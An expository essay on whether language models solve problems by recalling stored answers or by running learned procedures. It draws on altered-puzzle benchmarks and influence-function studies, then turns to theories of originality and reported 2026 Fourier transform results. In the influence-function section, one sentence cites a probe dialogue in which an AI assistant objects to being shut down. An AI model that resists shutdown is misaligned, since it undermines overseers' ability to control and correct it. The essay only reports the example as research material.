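| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped least, although it had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6. So a model can memorise a riddle without repeating its answer when the question changes. It is unclear what Gemini did differently. According to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the nine models used a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models therefore had little room to check their first answer, and the scores don't measure how they would do with more time.

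Most of these errors probably don't come from a missing procedure, since models that write working software can subtract five from six. The link between recall and errors supports the stored-answer explanation. But the researchers also counted newly invented tricks as clever readings, so some errors may come from a general habit of treating anything that looks like a riddle as a riddle. They discuss the objection that this habit is reasonable because riddles on the internet nearly always have a trick, and reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular question has one.

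### The same easy problem in new words

A more direct way to test whether a model lacks a procedure is to keep the altered problem's logic and replace its wording. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using well-known puzzles that they had edited to make trivial.

One of the puzzles concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because the difference between the sizes of any two groups keeps the same remainder when divided by 3. If they all became one colour, the other two groups would both be empty, so the difference between them would be 0, but none of the starting differences (2, 2 and 4) is a multiple of 3. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can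 pair off and all turn maroon. A third version has the same easy solution, but replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on 64 puzzles that the researchers put into all three forms. The first four models are reasoning models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Made easy | Made easy, in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
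| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models in this test did better on the easy problems when the wording was new. They must have had a procedure for the problems they solved only with the new wording, and the famous wording kept them from using it. But even with new wording, o1 missed about four in ten of the easy problems, so familiar wording can't explain all the errors.

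The researchers also read the solutions to a larger set of 97 edited puzzles. For 22 of them, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. On the easy chameleon puzzle, it gave the right answer for a bad reason, which a check of the final answer alone would have missed. It applied the old method to the new numbers, found that the remainders no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour was possible. That doesn't follow, and o1 never mentioned that the equal groups could pair off.

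### Typing errors and problems with no solution

A model might also treat an altered puzzle as a mistyped version of a famous one and answer the original. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 text problems and 57 image problems in Chinese, each paired with an altered version that needs a different solution. In one original, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

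On the text problems, o1 scored 86.1 per cent on the originals and 29.9 on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5 and 22.7. When told that the problems contained no mistakes and to take the wording literally, o1 scored 41.0 per cent on the altered versions and DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.3. Mistaking the changes for typing errors therefore explains some of o1's failures but very few of DeepSeek-R1's.

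Some of the altered problems had no solution, and the models were especially bad at recognising these. GPT-4.5 did so 13.1 per cent of the time, rising to 58.1 per cent when the prompt also told it to read literally and included one worked example of a different unsolvable problem. The example couldn't supply the answer to another problem, but it showed that "no solution" was an acceptable reply. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many of these problems as unsolvable but didn't do so without the extra help. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3.1 to 11.3 per cent, so it is unclear whether it lacked the ability or needed a stronger hint.

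### Methods applied where they don't fit

In mathematics it is easier to tell a stored answer from a misapplied method, because applying the old method to a changed problem usually gives a new number. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from a collection based on American school competitions and wrote two versions of each. The original method still solves the "simple" version, while the "hard" version looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different, more difficult method.

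In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit side by side is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups do. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit side by side with the second presenter in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30 per cent of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

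All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. o1-mini got 94.3 per cent of the originals right, 95.0 per cent of the simple versions and 78.5 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-4o got 67.0, 62.0 and 39.4 per cent. The hard versions really are harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models misapplied methods. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on hard versions gave the original problem's answer, so repeating a stored answer was not the main cause of their errors. But when the researchers read 20 errors by each of two models, they attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to some form of memorisation. In these cases the model had usually kept an assumption from the original problem or used its method without checking whether it still applied. These two percentages are rough, because the samples were small and classifying the errors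 was a matter of judgement.

In one of its mistakes, o1-mini carried over the instructions from a familiar problem but not the answer. The original problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the only one is 5. The hard version changes the equation and asks for the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly worked out the new solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both, as the original problem would have required.

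The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. The models then solved many hard versions they had failed before, but they also failed many they had solved, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. A model given the old solution doesn't need to recall it from training. Some of the new failures may be due to chance variation between attempts, but the rest must come from following the old method too closely.

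Another way to look for a missing procedure is to give the model the start of a correct solution. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested this on advanced problems that models had solved in their original form but failed in an altered one. An expert's opening steps helped significantly when only the surface of the problem had changed. In 90 cases the model succeeded only with the opening steps, and in 28 cases only without them. There was no significant gain when the change affected the mathematical core. This fits the idea that models often have a suitable procedure for a reworded problem but may lack one for a problem with new mathematics. But the opening steps also give away part of the plan, so they may do more than help the model use a procedure it already has.

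### Altered puzzles with reasoning mode on

In early 2025, reasoning mode did little to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with altered puzzles. Yan and colleagues found that the model solved 25.1 per cent of the altered text problems with reasoning mode and 26.8 per cent without it.

Later reasoning models did better. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles and tested eleven models, the best of which solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7 per cent and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, scored 29.5. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning mode may not explain the whole gap.

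Some of these variants are open to dispute. In a standard puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. The variant says that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from three companies answered 3/4, and one wrote that it took the phrase to mean a random direction, which is a reasonable guess given the odd wording. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, shows how much disputable items can affect results on a test that adds irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. Its author repeated the test in March 2026 on three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and again found a large drop in accuracy, but the drop shrank drastically once the author removed problems in which the added detail might reasonably affect the answer.

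In more recent tests, models still make errors with reasoning mode on. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems, with and without written reasoning. The models averaged 96 per cent on textbook exercises and 59 per cent on problems designed to mislead intuition. Written reasoning helped most models. The best score on the misleading problems was 84 per cent, by GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode.

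One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant should then switch. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and reveals the other one. If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host was certain to reveal the other sheep. If it hides the car, the host had a 50% chance of doing so. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car, and the contestant should stay. Several models wrongly answered that the contestant should switch.

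Avena and colleagues also disguised classic paradoxes without changing their answers, and accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent. In the experiment by Malek and colleagues, new wording raised accuracy. These results would both make sense if models store solutions that famous wording triggers. New wording would then hurt when the stored solution is right and help when it is wrong. Some of the stronger models recognised the paradoxes despite the disguise, so the fall probably understates how much models depend on stored solutions.

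Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, also find that reasoning models do clearly better than earlier models on variations of simple problems but still perform very unevenly across variations of equal difficulty.

Nobody appears to have published scores on altered riddles for the strongest models of late 2026 in reasoning mode. The nearest evidence comes from *TuringSpace* (2026), a November study of interactive CAPTCHAs. It examined the full reasoning of open-weight models in attempts that began with a wrong belief about how a puzzle worked. The models switched to the right belief in only 6.5 per cent of these attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

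In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it. In 89 per cent of these, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. In 86 per cent, it made up an observation. These models had a procedure that reached the right answer, but they rejected that answer because of a stored expectation, even with plenty of room to reason. The puzzles involve reading a screen and making moves, so the results may not apply to written riddles.

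## Tracing answers back to training text

Altered puzzles give only indirect evidence of what a model has stored, through its mistakes. Researchers can also ask which training documents an answer depends on. An answer retrieved from stored examples should depend mainly on a few documents that contain it, while an answer produced by a learned method should depend on documents that use or explain the method. Those same documents should also matter for other questions of the same type.

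The exact way to measure how much a training document affects a model's answers is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s.

### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more. Its formula is

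influence of x = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gₓ

Here gₓ is the gradient of the model's error on document x, and g is the gradient of the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. H, the *Hessian*, describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights move, so it measures how sharply that error rises when a weight moves away from its trained value.

Suppose a model has a single weight, its guess at a number, and trains on ten numbers that average 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the best guess is 5 and H is 1. The gradient for a new example, 16, is 5 − 16 = −11, so its influence on the guess is 11. Adding one example to ten scales this influence by a tenth, so the estimated change is 1.1. Retraining on all eleven numbers gives 66/11 = 6, a true change of 1. The estimate is slightly off because it extends a straight line from the current weight. Domingos's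 formula also compares gradients, but over the whole course of training.

A large model needs further approximations. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10^19 entries. A method called EK-FAC treats the layers as unrelated and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. The formula also strictly applies only where the error is at its minimum, and training usually stops before that point. Researchers therefore estimate how the model would change if the document counted for more but the model stayed close to its present weights and outputs.

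In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence on a typical output was spread over many training passages, so it didn't come from memorising a handful of them. In larger models, the most influential passages resembled the output in more abstract ways. For example, in one dialogue an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the passages that most influenced this reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks why its crew must leave.

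Grosse and colleagues expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a network's representations. The small network on the 113-hour clock went through this kind of change when it switched from using stored sums to using angles.

### Facts and calculations in Command R

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. They studied two versions of Cohere's language model Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Scoring every training document for one question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens).

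Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time, and measured influence on the whole response, including the written steps. In a blog post, Ruis and colleagues say they began the project expecting to find that the models were retrieving answers.

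For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For the mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as present if separate documents supplied all the steps. The table shows how often they found the answer.

| Questions | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
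| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For the question about the tallest mountain, four of the ten most influential documents contained the answer, and the top one was a list of trivia questions. The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, which may explain its lower figure.

Many of the sums had answers in the sample that did not appear in the influential documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found the answer to a step in a document outside the top 500. This check is much weaker for slopes and equations, where the search found only three such steps. Few documents contain a step like 74 − 93 = −19, so little can be inferred from not finding one near the top of the ranking.

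Ruis and colleagues also compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated, averaged 0.32 for two slope questions in the smaller model and 0.06 for two factual questions. Documents that helped with one slope question therefore tended to help with others, even when the numbers in the questions differed.

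Part of this agreement comes from layout. Two slope questions with different numbers but identically worded steps had an agreement of 0.89, while two with the same answer but differently formatted steps had an agreement of 0.55. To separate method from appearance, the researchers added questions that look like slope problems but state the slope in the prompt. Scores for one of these had an average agreement of only 0.05 with scores for the real slope questions. The separation was less clear for the equation questions, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the agreement between them.

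The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included one that gave the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A worksheet on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. It contained 5 − 3 = 2, a step in one of those questions, but that can't explain its influence on the rest.

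Programming text also ranked highly. Pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared in the top 50 documents for mathematical questions at least 50 times as often as the site's share of the training text would predict. However, code was also common among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers, and among the influential documents for the control questions, which needed no calculation. The high ranking of code is therefore weak evidence that the models learned their methods from it.

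### How widely the influence was spread

The models depended less on each document for the mathematical questions than for the factual ones, after adjusting for the amount of information in the response. The total influence also varied less between mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models drew on a more general set of documents for mathematics, whereas a factual answer depended on whether the sample happened to include the right documents.

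But individual documents also had a larger and more variable influence on the control answers than on the mathematical ones, although the model only had to read the control answers from the prompt. Strong dependence on individual documents is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is retrieving facts.

In the larger model, the top documents unexpectedly held a bigger share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also suspect noise, because the most influential document for one question about slopes was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

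### Whether the sample and the estimates support the conclusion

If Command R's training text ran to a trillion tokens, the sample contained one token in 400, so the models might retrieve their calculations from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant, and because the sample contained the answers to many steps but those answers were not influential. Their argument is convincing for the arithmetic, since a step such as 7 − 4 = 3 must be far more common in training text than the year a particular library opened, and the sample was large enough to contain the answers to many of the obscure factual questions.

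The approximations are harder to assess. The scores covered only the MLP layers and treated attention as fixed, although attention heads copy numbers from the prompt. Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may determine the particular numbers in a response, in which case the scores would mostly reflect the wording around those numbers. The documents would then look more general than the model's own calculation. The study also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

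The researchers checked the estimates by retraining on a smaller scale. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then removed 2,000 of them and trained it again. Accuracy was 57 per cent when the removed questions were chosen at random and 38 per cent when they were the ones estimated to be most influential. The estimates therefore identified examples that affected accuracy, but the test covered only a short final stage of training, not the trillions of tokens that come before it.

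Other evaluations have been less favourable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting, with a simple text search outperforming gradient-based methods on some benchmarks but not others.

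Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method on facts by training one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then traced the facts that only the first model had learned. On average, 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts and 66 per cent mentioned only one.

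So influential text often doesn't state a fact even when the model has learned it. A search for the answer among the top documents can fail even when the model is recalling something it stored, which makes the near-absence of mathematical answers there less conclusive. The contrast with factual questions remains, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

Removing the sentences also lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well enough. A model can evidently get some facts right without a sentence that links the two parts, for instance by guessing a common answer, so even factual recall does not always involve retrieving a document that states the fact.

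### Removing examples of a method

Researchers can remove examples of a method from a small model's training data and see whether the ability disappears. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, such as 17 × 2 + 6, but none that add and then multiply. They then tested the models on 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The larger model solved all 200, so it could combine the steps in an order that no training example had shown.

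The researchers then took a copy of this model saved when the skill was just appearing and continued training from it several times, each time leaving out one type of arithmetic text. They compared the results with those from leaving out the same amount of text at random.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Steps described in ordinary sentences | 144 |
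| Steps written as code | 139 |
| Single sums and products | 126 |
| Worked examples in the format of the test | 0 |

The ability depended heavily on worked examples, although none contained a test answer or even the right order of operations. These examples also taught the model the format of the test, so it may have scored zero without them partly because it couldn't lay out the answer. Removing code had little effect, but this doesn't contradict Ruis and colleagues, because the code only traced individual calculations and did not state a general formula.

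Lee and colleagues also estimated the influence of single blocks of text. The estimates predicted the effects of removing text very well over short stretches of training, but they were little better than chance over a full run. When the researchers changed the random starting point, the ranking of individual blocks changed almost completely, while the importance of each type of text stayed much the same. This may help explain why the agreement between the document scores of the two versions of Command R was only 0.02 when they answered the same questions, although they had trained on the same data. The type of document that supports an answer is probably a more dependable finding than the identity of any one document.

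### Learning a method from documents

A model's dependence on documents that explain a method isn't evidence that it retrieves answers. Someone who learned to calculate slopes from a textbook depends on that textbook but doesn't look up each slope in it. The clock network also depended on its training sums without looking up its answers in them.

A model can't work out a mountain's height from the heights of other mountains, so that fact has to appear somewhere in its training text. To find the slope between two new points, however, it needs only a method, the slope formula, which it can learn from documents about any other points.

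Kambhampati can accept this and still hold that models retrieve, since he thinks they imitate and combine worked steps. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that does something similar explicitly. As the model reasons, it looks up relevant procedures in an external store of 32 million short ones and applies them to the new problem. Evidence that a model uses methods therefore doesn't rule out retrieval.

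The results from Command R are evidence against the simpler claim that it recalls the answers to its calculations and pieces them together, but they don't show how general its methods are. The questions used small numbers and never had fractions as answers. The larger model solved equations reliably only when the unknown was called x and its value was positive. Ruis and colleagues also found no sign that documents about one type of calculation helped with another. These limits fit the narrow-procedures view better than the idea of a single general ability to do mathematics.

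Later work gives some evidence of wider transfer. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to the later stage of training that Ruis and colleagues left out. It found that difficult mathematics examples also helped with code, and easy code examples with mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested transfer by changing the training text. Small transformers trained first on the output of simple rule-based programs learned multiplication better than those trained first on web text. The benefit depended on how well the program matched the task, and some tasks did not benefit.

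## Whether running a learned procedure can be original

A model that has learned the slope formula from its training documents can calculate slopes that appear in none of them. These answers are new, but few people would call them original. Whether following a procedure can produce something original depends on what is new: the case, the use or the procedure itself.

A *new instance* is an unseen case of a learned rule, such as 60 + 52 for a clock network that was not trained on that pair.

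A *new use* applies a known procedure to a purpose it had not served before. In the 1580s, astronomers around Tycho Brahe multiplied long numbers with the help of trigonometric tables, which earlier astronomers had compiled for measuring the sky. They relied on identities such as

cos A × cos B = ½ [cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)]

which replaces a multiplication with an addition and a halving. To multiply 0.9397 by 0.5, they would find the two numbers in the table as the cosines of 20° and 60°. They would then look up the cosines of 40° and 80°, which are 0.7660 and 0.1736, and take half the total, 0.4698. Each step was familiar, but the combination saved a great deal of work.

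A *new procedure* is a method that its finder did not have before. The category has loose boundaries, since the astronomers' trick of multiplying with tables was both a new use of the tables and a new way to multiply. Logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614, soon replaced the trick.

### The argument that rules yield only instances

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She said that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also thought that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. So she accepted that a machine could produce complicated things that nobody had seen before, but denied that it would be their source.

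In language, a fixed set of rules can produce new sentences. "The dean's parrot resigned on Tuesday" is probably new, yet any English speaker can understand it. Noam Chomsky explains this by a finite grammar that generates an unlimited number of sentences, and he borrowed Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that language makes "infinite use of finite means". In *Current Issues in Linguistic Theory* (1964), he distinguished this "rule-governed creativity" from "rule-changing creativity", which alters the grammar. English speakers changed a rule when they cut "-aholic" out of "alcoholic", which is made from "alcohol" and "-ic", and used it to form "workaholic" and "shopaholic".

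Geoffrey Sampson, in *Two Ideas of Creativity* (2016), called the two kinds F-creativity, for "fixed", and E-creativity, for "enlarging". An E-creative work enlarges people's idea of what the activity can produce. Chomsky always thought the creative use of language involved more than unlimited output. People also say things that suit the situation without the situation dictating them, and a grammar doesn't explain how they choose what to say.

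The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction for ideas in general. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she describes a *conceptual space*, the set of ideas that a way of thinking allows, such as the melodies possible in tonal music. A composer can explore the space by writing another melody in a key, or transform it, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he gave up the home key, allowing music that the old rules excluded. Boden calls an idea "merely novel" if the rules behind familiar ideas could also have generated it, and "genuinely original" if they could not.

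By that test, every answer the clock network outputs for an unseen pair is merely novel. The same is true of a new slope that a model calculates, and of Qwen3-4B's sum of two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added before.

### Surprise, value and independence

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought that people overlook such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, nobody could learn anything by working out the consequences of a rule. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work did not come from teaching or from following well-known general principles.

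Surprise depends on the observer, so a critic could say that it reflects no credit on the machine. Turing answered that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us, but this only shows that people and machines are in the same position. A pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic, so surprise can't be enough for originality.

Rules can also define a space far too large for anyone to search. The rules of chess allow every game that anyone will ever play, yet chess players still call some games original. Boden accepts this, and in *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998) she writes that most professional scientists, artists and jazz musicians make "a justly respected living" out of exploration. In the second edition of *The Creative Mind* (2004) she defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are "new, surprising and valuable". Exploration can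 satisfy all three conditions, though most sums satisfy only the first.

She also distinguishes P-creative ideas ("P" for "psychological"), which are new to the person who has them, from H-creative ideas, which nobody in history has had before. James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform algorithm in 1965. Historians later found essentially the same method in a paper that Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote around 1805 but never published. Cooley and Tukey's idea was therefore P-creative but not H-creative.

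The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues in *Creativity Naturalized* (2009) that an original idea must come about at least partly independently of the models its maker could have copied. Gauss's earlier discovery therefore doesn't make Cooley and Tukey's algorithm less original, but a student who memorises their algorithm shows no originality by reproducing it. The independence need only be partial, since everyone learns most of what they know from others. Kronfeldner also requires spontaneity, meaning that the idea must be partly independent of its maker's plans, because nobody can fully plan an idea they don't yet have.

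Kronfeldner's account suits questions about networks because researchers can often check what a small network could have copied. A lookup table fails her condition completely, since someone else supplied every answer in it.

### Who originated the clock network's method

Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add using angles, although nothing in its training sums described that method. Lovelace's reason for denying originality to Babbage's engine doesn't apply here, because nobody ordered the network to use angles. The researchers had to take the network apart to find out what it was doing. Turing had expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

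The method was new to the network, which had no example of it to copy. But it was not historically new, since the identities it depends on are centuries old. In Boden's terms, it is at most P-creative. Other networks repeatedly learn versions of the same procedure, but that alone doesn't count against originality, since people also make the same discoveries independently.

It is less clear who or what deserves credit for the method. The experimenters chose the task, the design and the weight decay, all of which affected the outcome. Training shaped the method, and the finished network only runs it. A spider likewise spins its web by a procedure that evolution produced, and nobody credits the spider with inventing it. The most defensible description is that the method originated in training, and that each sum the finished network answers is a new instance of it.

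A language model that solves an open problem is a different case, because its weights normally stay fixed while it works. If it finds a new procedure, it does so by running procedures it has already learned.

### A faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes n measurements, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. The obvious method combines every sample with every frequency and takes n² steps. Cooley and Tukey's method transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the two results in about n steps. It splits each half in the same way until single samples remain. A list can be halved log₂ n times, so the total is about n log₂ n steps. For eight samples, that is 24 steps instead of 64.

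For six decades nobody improved on the fast Fourier transform's n log n steps by more than a constant factor. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers by one of its internal models on 372 open problems, and one of the papers gives a method that takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, reports that ε is 10⁻¹³. He calls the result amazing, because n log n had seemed to be the best anyone could do, but says it has "absolutely no practical value, for now".

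Other people soon increased the saving. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) raised ε to 0.0030201659 in November, building on work by several online contributors. On 24 November OpenAI released a much larger improvement, which cuts the number of operations to about n times the square root of log n. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the result. The paper presenting this improvement also proves that no method of this general type can do fundamentally better.

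The table shows what the formulas give for 2²⁰ samples, about a million, if all constant factors are ignored.

| Method | Growth in steps | Steps per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1,048,576 |
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | n log n | 20 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n(log n)^(1−10⁻¹³) | 19.999999999994 |
| Yao and Liu, November 2026 | n(log n)^0.9969798341 | 19.8 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about n(log n)^½ | 4.5 |

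The constant factors matter a great deal in practice. The November count also leaves out the time spent preparing constants and moving data, which makes up most of the running time of real programs, so scanners and phones will keep using the old method. This hardly affects whether the new procedures are original. Nobody had them before, so they are H-creative if anything a model produces can be.

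### Old parts and a new arrangement

The October release also contained a closely related algorithm that uses Fourier transforms to multiply whole numbers. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, breaks the algorithm into its parts, most of which are old.

The algorithm first arranges its numbers in a grid according to their remainders. With 15 numbers, number 7 goes to row 1 and column 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 2 when divided by 5. A transform along every row and then along every column gives the transform of the whole list. Longer lists need grids with more directions, one for each prime factor of the list's length. Rader's algorithm, from 1968, then breaks the short transform in each direction into steps that combine two numbers at a time. It does this by putting the positions in the order of the powers of a single number. Nguyen used the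 same ordering to interpret the network that multiplies on a 113-hour clock.

The algorithm's new idea is to carry out the two-number steps of many directions at the same time, instead of one direction after another. Where steps in k directions coincide, they form a Walsh transform on 2^k numbers, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform. The model then found a way to compute very large batches of Walsh transforms with slightly fewer steps than anyone had managed.

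David Harvey, a mathematician in Sydney, is one of the few people who know the older theory in detail. In 2021 he and Joris van der Hoeven reached a bound of n log n for multiplication, which they presented as confirming half of a 1971 conjecture that n log n is the true complexity. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says that the new method builds directly on theirs and that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible bound. He writes that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", but "This one was not." He congratulates the model on "its brilliant ideas".

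Harvey's note is early evidence. He had not checked most of the details, and he relied on Anthropic's Claude Fable to explain the paper to him. But his account of the older work is first-hand, and it makes the case awkward for both sides, because the parts came from the literature but the literature had also led people to expect that they could not be combined this way.

### Where exploration runs out

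The improvements that followed make Boden's distinction unusually concrete, because here the edge of a space can be given as a number. Yao and Liu kept earlier contributors' circuit, which uses building blocks of various sizes to carry out jobs of various sizes. The blocks' sizes add up to 239,134 and the jobs' sizes to 239,886, and the method saves steps because the blocks' total is smaller.

To find the largest saving ε the circuit supports, one raises every size to the power 1 − ε and compares the totals again. This shrinks large sizes proportionally more than small ones. The jobs are mostly larger than the blocks, so the jobs' total falls faster as ε rises. The two totals are equal when ε is about 0.003020165977, and the circuit fails the test above that value. Yao and Liu came within a ten-billionth of this value by tightening the estimates and increasing one setting from 7,760 to 11,640.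 Their result exceeded the previous certified saving by 5.9 × 10⁻⁹.

This is a very narrow kind of exploration. Yao and Liu used OpenAI's Codex throughout, including to derive the bounds and draft the paper. Someone who had seen models produce only this kind of work could reasonably conclude that they just apply existing methods to new cases.

The November algorithm writes the Walsh transform as a product of many operations that each multiply by plus or minus one, and handles many inputs together with suitably shifted signs. A polynomial then gives the exact result at almost every position, and its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operations. The algorithm corrects the few exceptions separately. This raised the saving from 0.003 to almost 0.5, which no adjustment of the earlier circuit could have done.

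Whether that counts as transforming a conceptual space depends on which space is meant. Relative to the earlier circuits, the change is a transformation. But the theorem concerns *linear circuits*, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The new method is one of these circuits, like Cooley and Tukey's, so in that larger space the model was exploring. Sampson's test gives a clearer answer, because the result showed that such circuits could do more than mathematicians had thought.

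Boden's sharper test, that a genuinely original idea could not have come from the old rules, would also exclude every fast Fourier transform, including Gauss's, because a list of all linear circuits would eventually include them. But nobody could get through such a list. Even for eight samples and 24 steps, with every constant chosen from eight values, there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to connect the circuit. Turing's point about consequences applies here, because a definition that includes an algorithm doesn't help anyone find it.

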